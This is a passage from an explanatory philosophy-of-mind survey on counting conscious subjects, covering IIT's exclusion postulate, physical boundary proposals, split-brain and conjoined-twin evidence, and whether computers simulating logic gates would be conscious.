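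Russellian panpsychists cannot accept this. They hold that experience is what has the physical structure, so if the laws of nature are the same, a difference in structure requires a difference in experience somewhere. The silicon brain and the organic brain differ in microscopic structure. A panpsychist would like to locate the difference in the tiny experiences of carbon and silicon atoms, but exclusion implies that atoms have no experiences of their own while they are part of a conscious brain.

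Mørch considers dropping exclusion. The atoms would then keep their experiences, but the brain's near-copies would be conscious too. IIT would also lose a possible explanation of dreamless sleep and anaesthesia, in which the brain's integrated information does not fall to zero. With exclusion, the person's consciousness would break up into many fainter ones if the brain's integrated information fell below that of some of its parts. Nobody has measured integrated information precisely enough to know whether this happens.

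Calculating everything at the grain of particles would also remove the conflict, but neurons, molecules or atoms would then score higher than the brain, and the person would have no experience. Mørch therefore suggests two less drastic changes.

One alternative rule applies exclusion separately at each grain. Systems at the same grain could not overlap, and a grain would have conscious systems only if integrated information was higher there than at every finer grain. This permits nesting between grains, so atoms inside a conscious brain could have their own experiences. The rule works only if the person's experience consists of the smaller experiences, so anyone who thinks that the smaller ones fuse and disappear cannot use it. It also has the strange consequence that the same experience could be both uniform and not uniform. The smallest patch of green that a person can see looks uniform,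 yet it might consist of still smaller experiences of blue and yellow.

The alternative is to let the fine structure affect the *qualities* of an experience but not its structure. To a person with a silicon brain, tomatoes and grass would look as different as they do to us, but in colours we cannot imagine. This keeps exclusion intact and may also help panpsychists explain how about 17 kinds of fundamental particle could give rise to a seemingly endless range of qualities. But nobody knows how a uniform quality could encode microscopic detail. IIT's proponents would also have to give up the claim that cause–effect structure at the selected grain accounts for the whole experience.

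### Boundaries in physics

In 1951 the physicist Erwin Schrödinger asked why consciousness appears at the level of the body, but seemingly not at the smaller scale of cells and organs or the larger scale of the state. Some theorists hope to answer by finding a boundary in nature, which would make comparing candidates unnecessary.

#### Non-separability

Arkhipov (2022), in *Non-separability of Physical Systems as a Foundation of Consciousness*, identifies consciousness with a feature of the mathematical function *f* that describes a system's state. In quantum physics this can be the wave function, and in classical physics a probability distribution over positions and momenta. Two variables are separable if the function is a product:

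f(x₁, x₂) = f₁(x₁) × f₂(x₂)

For example, suppose two switches are each on half of the time. If both are on 25% of the time, their joint state is a product, because ½ × ½ = ¼. If both are on 26% of the time, their joint state is not a product, and the switches are non-separable.

Arkhipov describes a system of ten variables whose function splits into five factors. Variables 1, 2 and 8 each stand alone, 9 and 10 form a pair, and 3 to 7 form a group of five. The pair and the group each have a very small amount of consciousness. Arkhipov argues that exclusion follows by definition, because if variables 3, 4 and 5 were separable from 6 and 7, the five would not form a non-separable group.

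This is correct, but it relies on an unstated maximality requirement. Variables 3, 4 and 5 may also be non-separable from one another. If so, they fail to be a subject only because they are non-separable from 6 and 7 too. Without those links, the three would be a subject, so whether they are conscious depends on their surroundings.

The rule may also permit overlap at the level of physical parts. When two particles attract each other, their positions are non-separable. But one can describe the same system by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and these two variables are separable. Arkhipov uses this example to show that strongly interacting systems can be unconscious, because only non-separability that remains under every permitted change of variables counts. It also shows that two separate factors can involve the same particles. In a larger system, two such factors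 might each contain several non-separable variables. They would then be two subjects that share all their matter but no variables.

The rule's sharp border is also a problem, because hardly anything is perfectly separable from its surroundings. Even distant brains affect each other slightly, so the rule, taken strictly, would merge them into one subject. Arkhipov accepts that many systems are only nearly separable, and suggests that the amount of consciousness shrinks smoothly towards zero as interactions weaken. That is a reasonable way to measure an amount, but it does not determine how weak a link must be to fall outside the border. Arkhipov also suggests that the hypothesis may be equivalent to IIT. This seems unlikely, because if a very weak link joined two tightly connected clusters, IIT could count two subjects, while strict non-separability would give one.

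#### Closed regions of the electromagnetic field

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy look for a border that is sharp from the start. The brain's electrical activity produces an electromagnetic field, which normally weakens with distance and has no edge. But field lines can form closed loops, as they do in knots of light that physicists have produced. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose that such loops can enclose a region of the brain's field and, for as long as they last, stop energy in the same range of wavelengths from passing in or out. They compare this to twisting a balloon until part of it closes off. Each closed region would have its own point of view, perhaps for a few milliseconds, before another one replaced it.

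They prefer a border of this kind partly because, under relativity, all observers would agree on whether a region was closed. Observers moving relative to one another can disagree about whether two distant events happen at the same time, so a subject that depended on exact synchrony might exist for one observer and not for another.

If such regions exist in brains, they would solve the problem of near-copies. Cutting a thin slice from the edge of a closed region leaves something that is not a closed region, because no field lines close along the cut. However, one closed region can contain another, and Gómez-Emilsson and Percy accept this. They allow for dozens or even billions of points of view in a single system, some smaller than a person's and some larger, and compare their number to the 30 trillion cells in a human body.

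They appeal to memory to explain why people notice only one. Of all the closed regions in a brain, perhaps just one includes activity from the areas that store the immediate past, and that information passes to its successors. This would explain why one series of experiences feels continuous and gets reported. The explanation does not rule out experience in the other regions. The theory's main weakness is that its evidence comes from optics and other areas of physics, and nobody has yet found closed regions of the right size and duration in a brain.

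#### Shared resonance

Tam Hunt and Jonathan Schooler's general resonance theory, set out in *The Easy Part of the Hard Problem*, starts from panpsychism and adds a mechanism by which minds combine. All physical things oscillate, and neighbouring things often settle into a common rhythm, as some fireflies do when they flash together. Hunt and Schooler propose that when conscious things share a rhythm, information flows between them faster and more freely, and they combine into a larger conscious thing.

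The border depends on how far a signal can travel in one cycle:

distance per cycle = speed ÷ frequency

For gamma waves in the human brain, Hunt and Schooler give a speed of about 10 metres per second and a frequency of about 40 cycles per second, so the distance travelled in one cycle is about 25 centimetres, enough to span the brain. For beta waves, at 0.23 metres per second and 25 cycles per second, it is only about 9 millimetres. As patterns of synchrony move around the brain, the conscious region gains some neurons and loses others.

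One of this theory's three main conjectures is that any conscious organism contains further conscious things at various levels. Hunt and Schooler adopt the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's line that "the many become one and are increased by one". On this view, when a thousand conscious neurons combine, there are 1,001 subjects. Hunt and Schooler contrast this with IIT, in which the smaller subjects lose their consciousness.

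Resonance does not remove near-copies either, since a thousand synchronized neurons include 999 synchronized neurons. Synchrony also comes in degrees and can extend across several people. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy ask what the theory implies about choirs and dancers, who share slower rhythms. Its proponents must either explain why the members of a conscious choir still have their own individual experiences or set a threshold that excludes the choir.

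### No definite number of subjects

All these rules assume that a system contains a definite number of subjects. Schwitzgebel and Nelson deny this because, on most scientific theories, consciousness depends on structures that can be more or less complete and connected. They therefore expect some systems to fall between zero subjects and one, or between one and several.

Their argument uses series of tiny changes, such as those by which a simple AI system might develop into an extremely sophisticated one. Either the system is conscious throughout, or it is never conscious, or it becomes conscious suddenly at one step, or for a time its consciousness is neither clearly absent nor clearly present. Some panpsychists will accept the first option, and people who deny that anything is conscious will accept the second. Everyone else must choose between a sudden jump and a gradual change.

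Schwitzgebel and Nelson think jumps are implausible because each step changes the system so little. Even when water freezes or a beam snaps, a close look reveals intermediate states. Someone who insists on a definite number must also make the very strong claim that no possible series has an unclear stretch. They count IIT's sharp jumps against the theory.

Their main example is an AI system in orbit that controls 200 robots on a planet, each with its own processors. If the connections are rich enough, the whole system is plausibly one subject with 200 bodies. If they are sparse, there are plausibly 200 subjects, or 201 if the orbiting part is conscious too. There are many degrees of connection between these extremes, and some robots may be more closely tied to the orbiter than others. Saying that a system halfway between the extremes contains 101 subjects would be misleading, because it would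 be nothing like a group of 101 people. A map of the connections would describe it better than any number. There is a similar series of cases between zero subjects and many. If the orbiter and robots all start out too simple for consciousness and improve together, they may pass through a stage at which it is unclear whether there are any subjects.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson distinguish two ways in which the number of subjects might not be a definite whole number. It might be *indeterminate* whether there are zero subjects or one. Or there might definitely be an *intermediate* amount. For example, if a workspace of size 1,000 produced no subject and one of size 2,000 produced exactly one, then one of size 1,500 might produce half a subject. They argue only that at least one of these is possible, and acknowledge that many philosophers find fractions of a subject harder to accept than indeterminacy.

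Suppose two alien brains each have a million experiences of their own and share one, the faint sound of a distant motor. They are plausibly two subjects. Now suppose they share a million experiences and differ only in that one experiences a green dot and the other a red dot. This looks more like one slightly disunified subject. If the brains gradually change from the first arrangement to the second, there seems to be no point at which two subjects become one.

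One could still count two overlapping bundles of experience at every stage, as one can count two sets of numbers that share almost all their members. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that it would be wrong to find two subjects in a system that acts and introspects almost exactly like one. On their reply, the count depends partly on what is useful, as it does when Sider counts rocks and houses.

#### Whether experience can be indeterminate

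The usual objection is that nobody can conceive of a state between having an experience and having none. Schwitzgebel and Nelson put it forcefully themselves. Their example removes the taste and warmth from the experience of Proust's narrator, leaving only the memory of Combray, then reduces that to the memory of a flame, and then to a vague glow. However faint the experience becomes, it is still an experience until it vanishes. Simon has argued on related grounds that there are no borderline cases of consciousness.

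Schwitzgebel and Nelson answer that the test is unfair. To imagine what a borderline case is like, a person would have to imagine one definite experience, which a borderline case lacks. Likewise, nobody can imagine two partly separate experiences together in a single act without unifying them. A creature with partly independent tentacles might remember such a state through equally disunified memories. Our imagination would fail even if such states were possible, so its failure is weak evidence against them. The positive evidence still has to come from the series of tiny changes.

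Cutter objects more specifically to indeterminacy about intense experiences. If an advanced AI behaves as though it is in intense pain, Cutter finds it impossible to believe that there is no fact about whether it feels agony or nothing at all. It might still be indeterminate whether a snail has a faint experience or none. Schwitzgebel and Nelson can avoid cases like the AI's if the first experiences in a series are always faint, but not every theory guarantees this. A workspace could carry detailed information about an injury and still be only just large enough, or not quite large enough, to count as global.

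The objection has less force if the number of subjects is indeterminate only between one and several. Each pain in the system of robots could still be definitely felt, even if it was indeterminate which other experiences it was unified with. But this is still hard to accept for anyone who thinks that unity is a basic feature of reality and that nothing basic can be vague. Dualists and panpsychists are more likely than physicalists to hold both views.

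Indeterminacy gives physicalists another way to respond to Unger's puzzle. There might be one definite experience in a brain and no fact about exactly which neurons it depends on, just as there is no fact about exactly which droplets belong to a cloud. Cutter would object that it would then be indeterminate whether each of the near-identical sets of neurons has a vivid experience or none. But that assumes that the subjects of experience are sets of neurons. If a subject is a bundle of experiences, as Schwitzgebel and Nelson define it, the bundle can be definite even if its physical boundary is not. Cutter could restate the puzzle by treating a pain as an event in the brain, since the same event without the movement of one particle would seem to be a pain too. But then it would be indeterminate how far the pain extends in the brain, not whether it hurts. IIT's proponents cannot use this solution,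 because they identify each experience with the structure of one exact set of units.

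## Split brains, joined twins and other brain evidence

The rival rules imply different numbers of subjects for the same brain, so brains with unusual connections might help to choose between them. To show that two subjects overlap, an observation would have to establish that there are two subjects and that they share units or experiences. Even the first is hard to establish in an ordinary person, who gives only one stream of reports. The best cases are split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain, and twins born with connected brains. Both provide two sources of responses, which partly agree and partly conflict.

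### The classic split-brain experiments

The corpus callosum, a bundle of about 250 million nerve fibres, joins the brain's two hemispheres. Surgeons sometimes cut it as a last-resort treatment for severe epilepsy. Patients usually seem normal in daily life after they recover. In the 1960s the neuroscientist Roger Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga revealed the effects of the operation by presenting information to one hemisphere at a time. Each hemisphere controls the opposite hand and receives the opposite half of the visual field, and in most people only the left hemisphere can produce speech.

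*New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) gives the example of a patient who holds a comb in the left hand with their eyes closed. The patient cannot say what the object is but, when asked to use it, runs it through their hair. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar result with words. If "hot" appears on the left and "dog" on the right, the patient reports seeing only "dog", while the left hand draws a fire. The patient never combines the two words into "hot dog".

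The two hands can also conflict. The MIT Press Reader's *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness* describes a patient who was asked how many seizures she had had since her operation. Her right hand held up two fingers, and her left hand reached over and forced them down. She said that her left hand often did things on its own.

### One subject, two, or two that share experiences

Philosophers interpret these results in three main ways. On the first view, which Bayne defends, the patient is still one subject, and the operation disrupts only the flow of information. On the second, each hemisphere has its own subject. On the third, called partial unity, there are two streams of experience that share some experiences. For example, a feeling of fear might be unified both with the sight of "dog" and with the sight of "hot", although the two sights are not unified with each other.

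Mørch lists Thomas Nagel, Michael Lockwood and Elizabeth Schechter as philosophers who interpret split brains in the third way. But in 1971 Nagel doubted that these patients have any whole number of minds, which is closer to Schwitzgebel and Nelson's position. Cochrane writes in *A Case of Shared Consciousness* (2020) that Lockwood later expressed doubts about partial unity, and that Schechter defended it in 2014 but did not adopt it in a 2018 book.

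Partial unity has the advantage of matching the degree of unity in experience to the degree of connection in the brain. The usual objection is that nobody can imagine such a state, but Schechter replies that nobody can imagine having two separate streams at once either. A more serious difficulty is that the evidence for a shared emotion fits the second view equally well, because each hemisphere could have its own copy of the fear.

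Partial unity is the only view that requires shared experiences, which Mørch's argument would rule out. But the second view can also conflict with the exclusion postulate. Both hemispheres receive signals from the same structures beneath the cortex, and if these structures belonged to the substrates of both subjects, the two conscious systems would overlap. IIT's proponents can avoid this conflict by treating the shared structures as background that affects both subjects without belonging to either.

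Tononi's *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004) modelled the split-brain operation with two hemispheres and one element beneath them that gave both the same input. Cutting the connections between the hemispheres replaced the main complex with two smaller ones. A third complex, with a much lower score, contained both hemispheres and the shared element. The early theory therefore implied two subjects inside a third, very faint one. Under the exclusion postulate, the third complex has no experience. The experiments give no reason to prefer two subjects or three, since the patient's speech and hand movements would be the same in both cases.

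### Pinto's challenge

According to the British Psychological Society, Sperry hinted at exceptions to the classic pattern, but nobody seems to have tested them systematically for decades. Earlier reports were mostly qualitative (Oxford University Press, 2017), so they could not show whether the separation was complete or just large.

In *Split brain* (2017), Yair Pinto and colleagues ran five experiments with two patients, after confirming with scans that surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum. Images appeared on the left or the right, and the patients responded by speaking or by using one hand. Both patients could tell whether an image was present anywhere in the visual field, and they identified and located it far more often than chance. It made no difference which hand they used or whether they spoke, even when they were confident in their answers. Yet they could not compare an image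 on the left with one on the right. Pinto's team concluded that the operation had divided perception but left one conscious subject. In *Visual integration across fixation* (2023), Pinto, Villa and colleagues again concluded that automatic processes split while conscious ones stay unified.

Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) suggest that the hemispheres could have been cueing each other. For instance, one hemisphere might produce a small movement that gives the other a hint about what was on the screen. Two subjects could then give consistent answers without sharing any experience.

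If Pinto's team is right, the results are a problem for IIT too. Under the exclusion postulate, a fully split brain could remain one subject only if the connections beneath the cortex kept the φs of the whole above that of either hemisphere, and in Tononi's model they fell far short of doing so.

### One centimetre of fibres

Bekir and colleagues tested four more patients between one and six years after surgery. Three of them (NR, TJ and LJ) had a completely cut corpus callosum. The fourth, BT, still had about one centimetre of the splenium, the back part of the corpus callosum, because the surgeon had stopped early for safety.

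In one test, an experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient indicated the same place on that hand or on the other one. In another, the patient named objects by touch. The table gives the number of correct answers.

| Patient | Touch, same hand | Touch, other hand | Objects named, right hand | Objects named, left hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT (splenium intact) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
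| NR | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| TJ | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 1 |
| LJ | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

TJ said she felt nothing when she held an object in her left hand, although she had located touches within each hand without error. BT, by contrast, performed like someone with an intact corpus callosum on every task, including tasks that anatomists would not expect the splenium to support. Bekir and colleagues take the results of the other three as evidence against Pinto's claim. But some of the scores are based on very few trials. If NR had correctly named one more object held in the left hand, the researchers would have counted the score as a success.

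Brain scans of the same group showed a similar pattern. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, a 2025 study by Tyler Santander and colleagues, reports that a small remnant of the corpus callosum can keep the hemispheres' activity fully integrated. A complete cut severely disrupted the networks that normally span both hemispheres, according to a conference summary by Volz, one of the researchers. A Cognitive Neuroscience Society poster reports that some networks for sensation and movement still seemed integrated after a complete cut.

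These findings are relevant to Tononi and Boly's prediction, based on the exclusion postulate, that if transmission through the corpus callosum gradually weakened, a minor change in traffic would suddenly split one consciousness into two. This is Koch's brain-bridging case in reverse. BT's results suggest there may be a threshold, since an earlier patient, JKN, who may have kept less of the splenium, did show some disconnection. But JKN was probably tested within a year of surgery, whereas BT's brain had six years to reorganise.

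A threshold in performance need not coincide with a change in the number of subjects, since under IIT the patient might keep answering normally as the split happened. A direct test would require weakening the connection between the hemispheres reversibly in one person and calculating φs at each step, which nobody can do. Even a sudden loss of coordination at the predicted point would not establish exclusion, because someone who accepts overlapping subjects could say that both hemispheres had been conscious all along and only the larger subject had disappeared.

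### The Hogan twins

Tatiana and Krista Hogan, born in 2006, are joined at the head. A thin band of neural tissue connects their thalami, the structures deep in the brain that relay signals from every sense except smell. Cochrane's account relies mainly on documentaries and newspaper articles, because no scientist had published a thorough first-hand study.

With her own eyes covered, Tatiana can report what both of Krista's eyes see, while Krista can report what one of Tatiana's eyes sees. Each can tell when and where someone touches the other. Krista dislikes ketchup and tries to stop Tatiana from eating it. The twins also say they talk to each other in their heads. Cochrane suggests testing this by having them silently agree on a number between one and a thousand and then say it aloud at the same time.

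The twins are very probably two subjects. They have different preferences, sometimes fight, and can sleep at different times. Each seems to control some movements that the other does not. When Tatiana hurt her buttock while sledging, Krista said she had felt it but it hadn't hurt her. But when they had a headache, Tatiana said they both had it.

The headache could have been a single pain that belonged to both twins, or each twin could have had her own. Separate pains could arise if a signal branched before it became conscious and then produced an experience in each brain, or if one twin's experience caused a matching experience in the other. Cochrane concedes that even perfectly matching reports would not rule out separate pains. Different reactions would not rule out a shared pain either, since one twin could attend to it more than the other.

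Cochrane therefore argues from how brains process information:

1. The brain has no single place where all information must arrive to become conscious.
2. Each feature of an experience is instead located where the brain processes that feature, and the brain generally does not copy it elsewhere.
3. Some important processing of pain takes place in the thalamus or before signals reach it.
4. When Tatiana feels a pain in Krista's arm, she has access to this processing in Krista's brain.
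5. The twins therefore share at least part of the same pain.

The second step is the weakest. Bayne holds that the parts of an experience become conscious only together, and the philosopher Jesse Prinz holds that signals become conscious only if they interact with later stages of processing. The twins might share the early signal but not the interactions that make it conscious. Cochrane replies that these interactions could make a pain conscious without being where the pain is located. This reply works only if the early signal already has the character of pain. Otherwise the twins share a cause of their experiences, but each has her own pain.

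In principle, an experimenter could try to change how the pain feels to one twin without changing how it feels to the other. If this is possible, each twin has their own copy of the pain. But the experimenter would have to change the feeling itself, not just the twin's attention or ability to report it, and current neuroscience can't do that.

IIT's proponents can accept that the twins have copies. Tononi and Boly expect sensory pathways to lie outside the main complex, so the connected thalami could supply both twins with information without belonging to either subject. Proponents would find it harder to explain a case Cochrane imagines, in which both twins report seeing movement while the motion area V5 is active in only one brain. If that area belonged to one twin's complex, exclusion would prevent it from belonging to the other's. The second twin's experience of movement would then need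 its own units, and researchers could look for them. Failing to find any would be evidence for sharing, although the signal might branch at a later stage.

### When half a brain falls silent

Before some operations, doctors use the Wada test, in which they anaesthetise one hemisphere at a time to locate a patient's language and memory. Blackmon quotes a patient who noticed nothing different when the right hemisphere was anaesthetised. With the left anaesthetised, the patient still recognised objects but felt as though every word was on the tip of the tongue.

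Blackmon argues that the remaining hemisphere must have noticed the missing words, since the other was anaesthetised. Noticing a loss seems to require having experienced what it was like before, so he infers that the remaining hemisphere was already conscious before the anaesthetic. It was also part of a larger conscious region then, so the two conscious regions must have overlapped. He makes the same argument about strokes, citing the neuroanatomist Jill Bolte Taylor, who noticed during her own stroke that she could no longer distinguish the writing on a business card from its background.

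According to IIT, the main complex can change its borders. It spans both hemispheres while both work, shrinks to the right one when an anaesthetic silences the left, and expands again when the anaesthetic wears off. The right hemisphere therefore has an experience of its own only while the anaesthetic lasts.

Blackmon objects that the right hemisphere would then either falsely remember having been conscious or remember what it was like to be a different conscious system. He also points out that the borders of a disabled region can shift while blood flow is briefly interrupted, and that a magnetic pulse can disable part of the cortex for milliseconds. On IIT's account, many subjects would appear and disappear in quick succession, some lasting only a fraction of a second.

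The objection about memory is less convincing than it looks, because it assumes that a memory is accurate only if exactly the same units had the original experience. Ordinary memory does not meet that standard, since people lose neurons and still remember their childhoods. The right hemisphere could have stored information while it was part of the larger subject. Patients notice what they have lost instead of acting as if they had just woken without memories, and Blackmon considers this evidence for overlap. But the exclusion postulate is compatible with the same behaviour, because it allows a part without its own experience to store memories. The very brief subjects are a problem for the postulate, but they do not show that the hemisphere was conscious before.

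IIT's account would be undermined if researchers found that one hemisphere of a healthy person's brain had a higher φs than any system spanning both hemispheres. Exclusion would then rule out a single subject spanning the hemispheres, even though healthy people seem to experience both sides of the visual field together. The opposite result would fit IIT, but it would not refute the view that each hemisphere is also conscious.

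#### Isolated hemispheres

A hemispherotomy is more drastic than cutting the corpus callosum. Surgeons remove some diseased tissue from one hemisphere and disconnect the rest of the hemisphere from almost the entire nervous system, so it can no longer receive sensory signals or control movement. In *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) studied the default-mode network in 26 people after this operation and in 24 healthy volunteers. This network is a group of brain regions that is more active when people daydream or remember. The researchers regard its activity as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness.

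Eight patients had enough undamaged tissue for researchers to scan the network in the isolated hemisphere. Activity in its regions still rose and fell together, with no significant link to the other hemisphere. In two patients also scanned before surgery, one network had divided into two. The isolated hemispheres showed less of the usual opposition between this network and other areas, which suggests that their consciousness, if they had any, was reduced.

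Bauer and colleagues propose testing an isolated hemisphere with the perturbational complexity index, a measure based on IIT. Researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and measure the complexity of its electrical response. Tononi and Boly report that the index is high when people are awake or dreaming and low in dreamless sleep. A high value in an isolated hemisphere would suggest that it can support experience without any input. But exclusion allows this, because the two hemispheres would then be separate systems. The result would not show whether the isolated hemisphere had its own experience before the operation.

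### Driving while listening

An intact brain might also divide temporarily. In *Functional split brain in a driving/listening paradigm*, Sasai, Boly and colleagues (2016) scanned 13 men aged 22 to 34 as they drove in a simulator and tried to stay in the centre of the track. The men listened to navigation instructions, which they needed for driving, in one condition and to an unrelated radio show in the other.

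Participants drove equally well whether they were listening to a radio show or to navigation instructions. However, the review *Neural Correlates of Simulated Driving While Performing a Secondary Task* reports that the brain networks for driving and listening were less connected during the radio show and shared more information during the instructions. Sasai and colleagues suggest that a single brain may sometimes support two independent streams of activity, as in a patient with a split brain.

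If each stream were conscious, there would be two subjects in one head, and they could be disjoint, as exclusion requires. In UW-Madison's *Your brain while driving*, Tononi, who took part in the study, suggests that the driver may instead have one conscious stream and attend little to the road, or that the driving may become unconscious. In their later overview, Tononi and Boly still treat the question as open.

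An article in *Discover* objects that another part of the brain might combine information from both networks into a single experience. Navigation instructions tell the driver what to do next, so activity in the two networks should be more closely related while the driver hears them than during an unrelated radio show, however many conscious subjects there are. The scans measured statistical relations between brain areas, not φs, so they cannot show that there were two complexes.

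In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a larger set of experiments testing IIT against global workspace theory. The experiments measured where brain activity carried information about visible images, how long that activity lasted and how brain areas synchronised. These measurements are not evidence for or against exclusion because they concern only the person who sees the images.

### Subjects that cannot report

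The right hemisphere of a split-brain patient can use a hand to answer questions, and both Hogan twins can speak. A conscious visual area inside an ordinary brain would have no hand or voice of its own. If the unseen squares in Lamme's experiment produced an experience there, the volunteer would still say there had been no squares.

Let N be the hypothesis that the visual area is a nested subject, and suppose that such a subject could not affect what the person reports. Then:

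p(no separate report | N) = p(no separate report | not N) = 1

By Bayes' rule, the absence of a separate report does not change the probability of N, so it is not evidence for or against the subject's existence.

Subjects that do have some control over speech could be just as hard to detect. Blackmon imagines many overlapping subjects in one brain, each of which introspects and finds no others. They would share one mouth and produce one report, and each could take that report to be its own.

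Giving the visual area its own means of communication would not be a reliable test either. To answer a question about squares, the area would need connections that let it understand the question and form a reply. Adding those connections would change the system, so a positive answer might come from a subject that the change had created.

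## Applying the rules to machines with modules

Machines are in some ways easier to test than brains, because an engineer can read the state of any part, change one connection at a time and restore it afterwards. But applying a rule about overlap requires identifying the candidates to compare, and in a machine it is not obvious what they are. A module may be a separate circuit, or it may be a piece of software that shares its circuits with everything else the machine runs.

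### Hardware or computation

Suppose a robot's program has a vision module and a planning module that exchange messages, and one processor runs them in turn. A diagram of the program shows two boxes with arrows between them. The processor has no separate parts corresponding to those boxes, because the same circuits work on vision at one moment and on planning the next.

Functionalists focus on the computation, so if the program has the right organisation, the vision module, the planning module and the whole program are all candidate subjects. IIT's proponents apply their test to the physical units instead. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that the logic of a program may be highly integrated while the hardware that executes it is not. Tononi and Koch compare a simulated brain to a simulated star, which does not bend space and time around the computer that runs the simulation.

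The two software modules have no φs because they are not sets of physical units. The exclusion postulate therefore does not eliminate them on the grounds that another candidate has a higher φs.

Other theories allow either interpretation. According to *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), one can understand a global workspace as a function or as a physical arrangement. If it is a function, even a giant table that lists an output for every input might implement a workspace. A functionalist would need a principled way to tell which input–output functions involve a workspace, and nobody has developed one.

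### A computer that simulates four logic gates

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, ask whether a perfect simulation would share the experience of the system it simulates if IIT were true. Their target is a system of four logic gates, P, Q, R and S. They simulate it on a model of a simple stored-program computer, the standard design in which memory holds both the program and the data. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, describe how the computer works:

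1. Four data registers hold the present state of the simulated P, Q, R and S.
2. Other registers hold the program, which encodes the target's table of transitions.
3. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects which of its inputs to pass on, combines the present state with the table to find the next state.
4. Buffer units store the result until a clock lets the data registers take it over.

This takes eight updates, during which the data registers stay the same. Apart from the delay, the computer and the target go through the same sequence of states indefinitely. IIT's analysis of the two gives very different results:

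| | Target | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Updates per simulated step | 1 | 8 |
| φs of the whole | Above zero | 0 |
| Complexes | 1 | 24 |
| Φ of each complex | High for its size | 6 or less |

According to *Only what exists can cause*, the computer's small complexes include its memory registers and its clock. The researchers analysed a second target to check that the result did not depend on what the target did. This target implements Rule 110, under which each cell in a row updates according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. Its cause–effect structure was very different from that of the first target. The computer simulated it just as faithfully, but the computer's own structures remained small and simple.

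Findlay and colleagues conclude that a digital computer could simulate a person's behaviour, possibly even by simulating the person's neurons, without having the person's experiences. Engineers could extend the design to any size, but a larger memory or a more sophisticated program would not make the whole computer more integrated.

Signals in the computer have to pass through a few central components, and these bottlenecks prevent a large complex from forming. For example, if the clock drives the other units and nothing feeds back into it, any candidate that combines it with other units has a φs of zero.

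The whole computer fails to be a subject because it is reducible, not because one of its parts has a higher φs, so exclusion matters less here than it might seem. Someone who dropped exclusion and kept the rest of IIT might find more subjects among the overlapping groups of units inside the registers, but the whole computer would still not be one.

The computer would still contain some experience, because each of the 24 complexes would have a minimal one. Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* describes IIT as potentially more liberal about machines than its main rivals, since it implies that some current AI systems are already at least slightly conscious. If Findlay and colleagues are right, that slight consciousness belongs to pieces of hardware and not to anything we would call the AI. A robot's memory register would not see what the robot's camera records, and its experience would be much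 the same if the robot were doing a different task, such as accounting.

### Whether a coarser grain would change the result

The computer looks less fragmented when described more coarsely. Suppose someone divides the 117 units into four blocks, each containing one data register, and records the registers' states every eight updates. As long as the program stays in place, the blocks go through the same transitions as P, Q, R and S. If the blocks counted as units, the computer would seem to have the target's causal structure, and therefore its experience.

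Marshall, Findlay and colleagues found that analysing the machine at coarser grains does not make it irreducible. The units that satisfy IIT's requirements do not match the groups that carry out the simulation, and the bottlenecks remain. IIT requires a larger unit to be integrated in its own right, so grouping a reducible machine's parts into larger units is not enough to make the machine irreducible.

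This is consistent, but it makes the result depend on a rule about what counts as a unit. A functionalist can ask why four blocks that behave like four gates should not count as units because of how they work inside. IIT's proponents reply that real causal power cannot come from units that lack it. This is an assumption about existence, and the simulation provides no evidence for it.

Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory: the good, the bad and the misunderstood*, raise the more technical objection that nobody has investigated how to carry out IIT's search over all grains for a real physical system. The published examples assume that their units have no smaller parts, but a real logic gate consists of transistors, which consist of atoms.

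The calculation also works only if the present state determines the probabilities of the next state, and in many coarse descriptions it does not. For example, suppose one describes the simulating computer only by its four data registers, one update at a time. The registers can stay the same for several updates, and when they next change depends on how long ago they last changed, which cannot be read from their present state. Barrett and colleagues argue that φs is undefined for such descriptions, and that a search over all grains will usually include some of them.

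The analysis establishes what IIT implies about a 117-unit model, but extending it to real chips takes further assumptions. Tononi and Koch were more cautious about real computers in the preprint of their paper. They suspected that a computer would break down into many small complexes because each component connects to few others, and that these complexes would exist at the clock's very fast time scale.

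Recent changes to IIT create another difficulty. Tononi and Boly now hold that an elementary unit exists intrinsically only if both of its possible states have some chance of occurring. The target and the computer are both deterministic, so both would fail this requirement. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues plan to include controlled randomness in both the target and the computer when they study other designs.

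### What a simulation would have to reproduce

Functionalists can also accept that matching outputs are not enough. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, require a simulation to respond as the original would when someone intervenes on its internal parts. They illustrate this with a system that has two on–off variables, x and y, and an input, u:

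next x = y

next y = x ⊕ u

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1, and otherwise 0. The system's output is x. Three machines can produce the same outputs:

- A recurrent machine keeps x and y in two registers and overwrites them at every step.
- An unfolded machine has a separate pair of units for every step and never reuses them. It needs 202 units to cover 100 steps and the starting state.
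- A lookup table stores the correct output for every possible history of inputs.

If x starts at 0, y starts at 1 and u stays at 0, the output alternates between 0 and 1, starting with 0. If someone holds the recurrent machine's y register at 1, the output becomes 0, 1, 1, 1 and stays at 1. To get the same effect in the unfolded machine, they would have to hold a different unit at every step. The lookup table may have no part that corresponds to y. Only the recurrent machine has the original's internal organisation in Kanai and Ma's sense.

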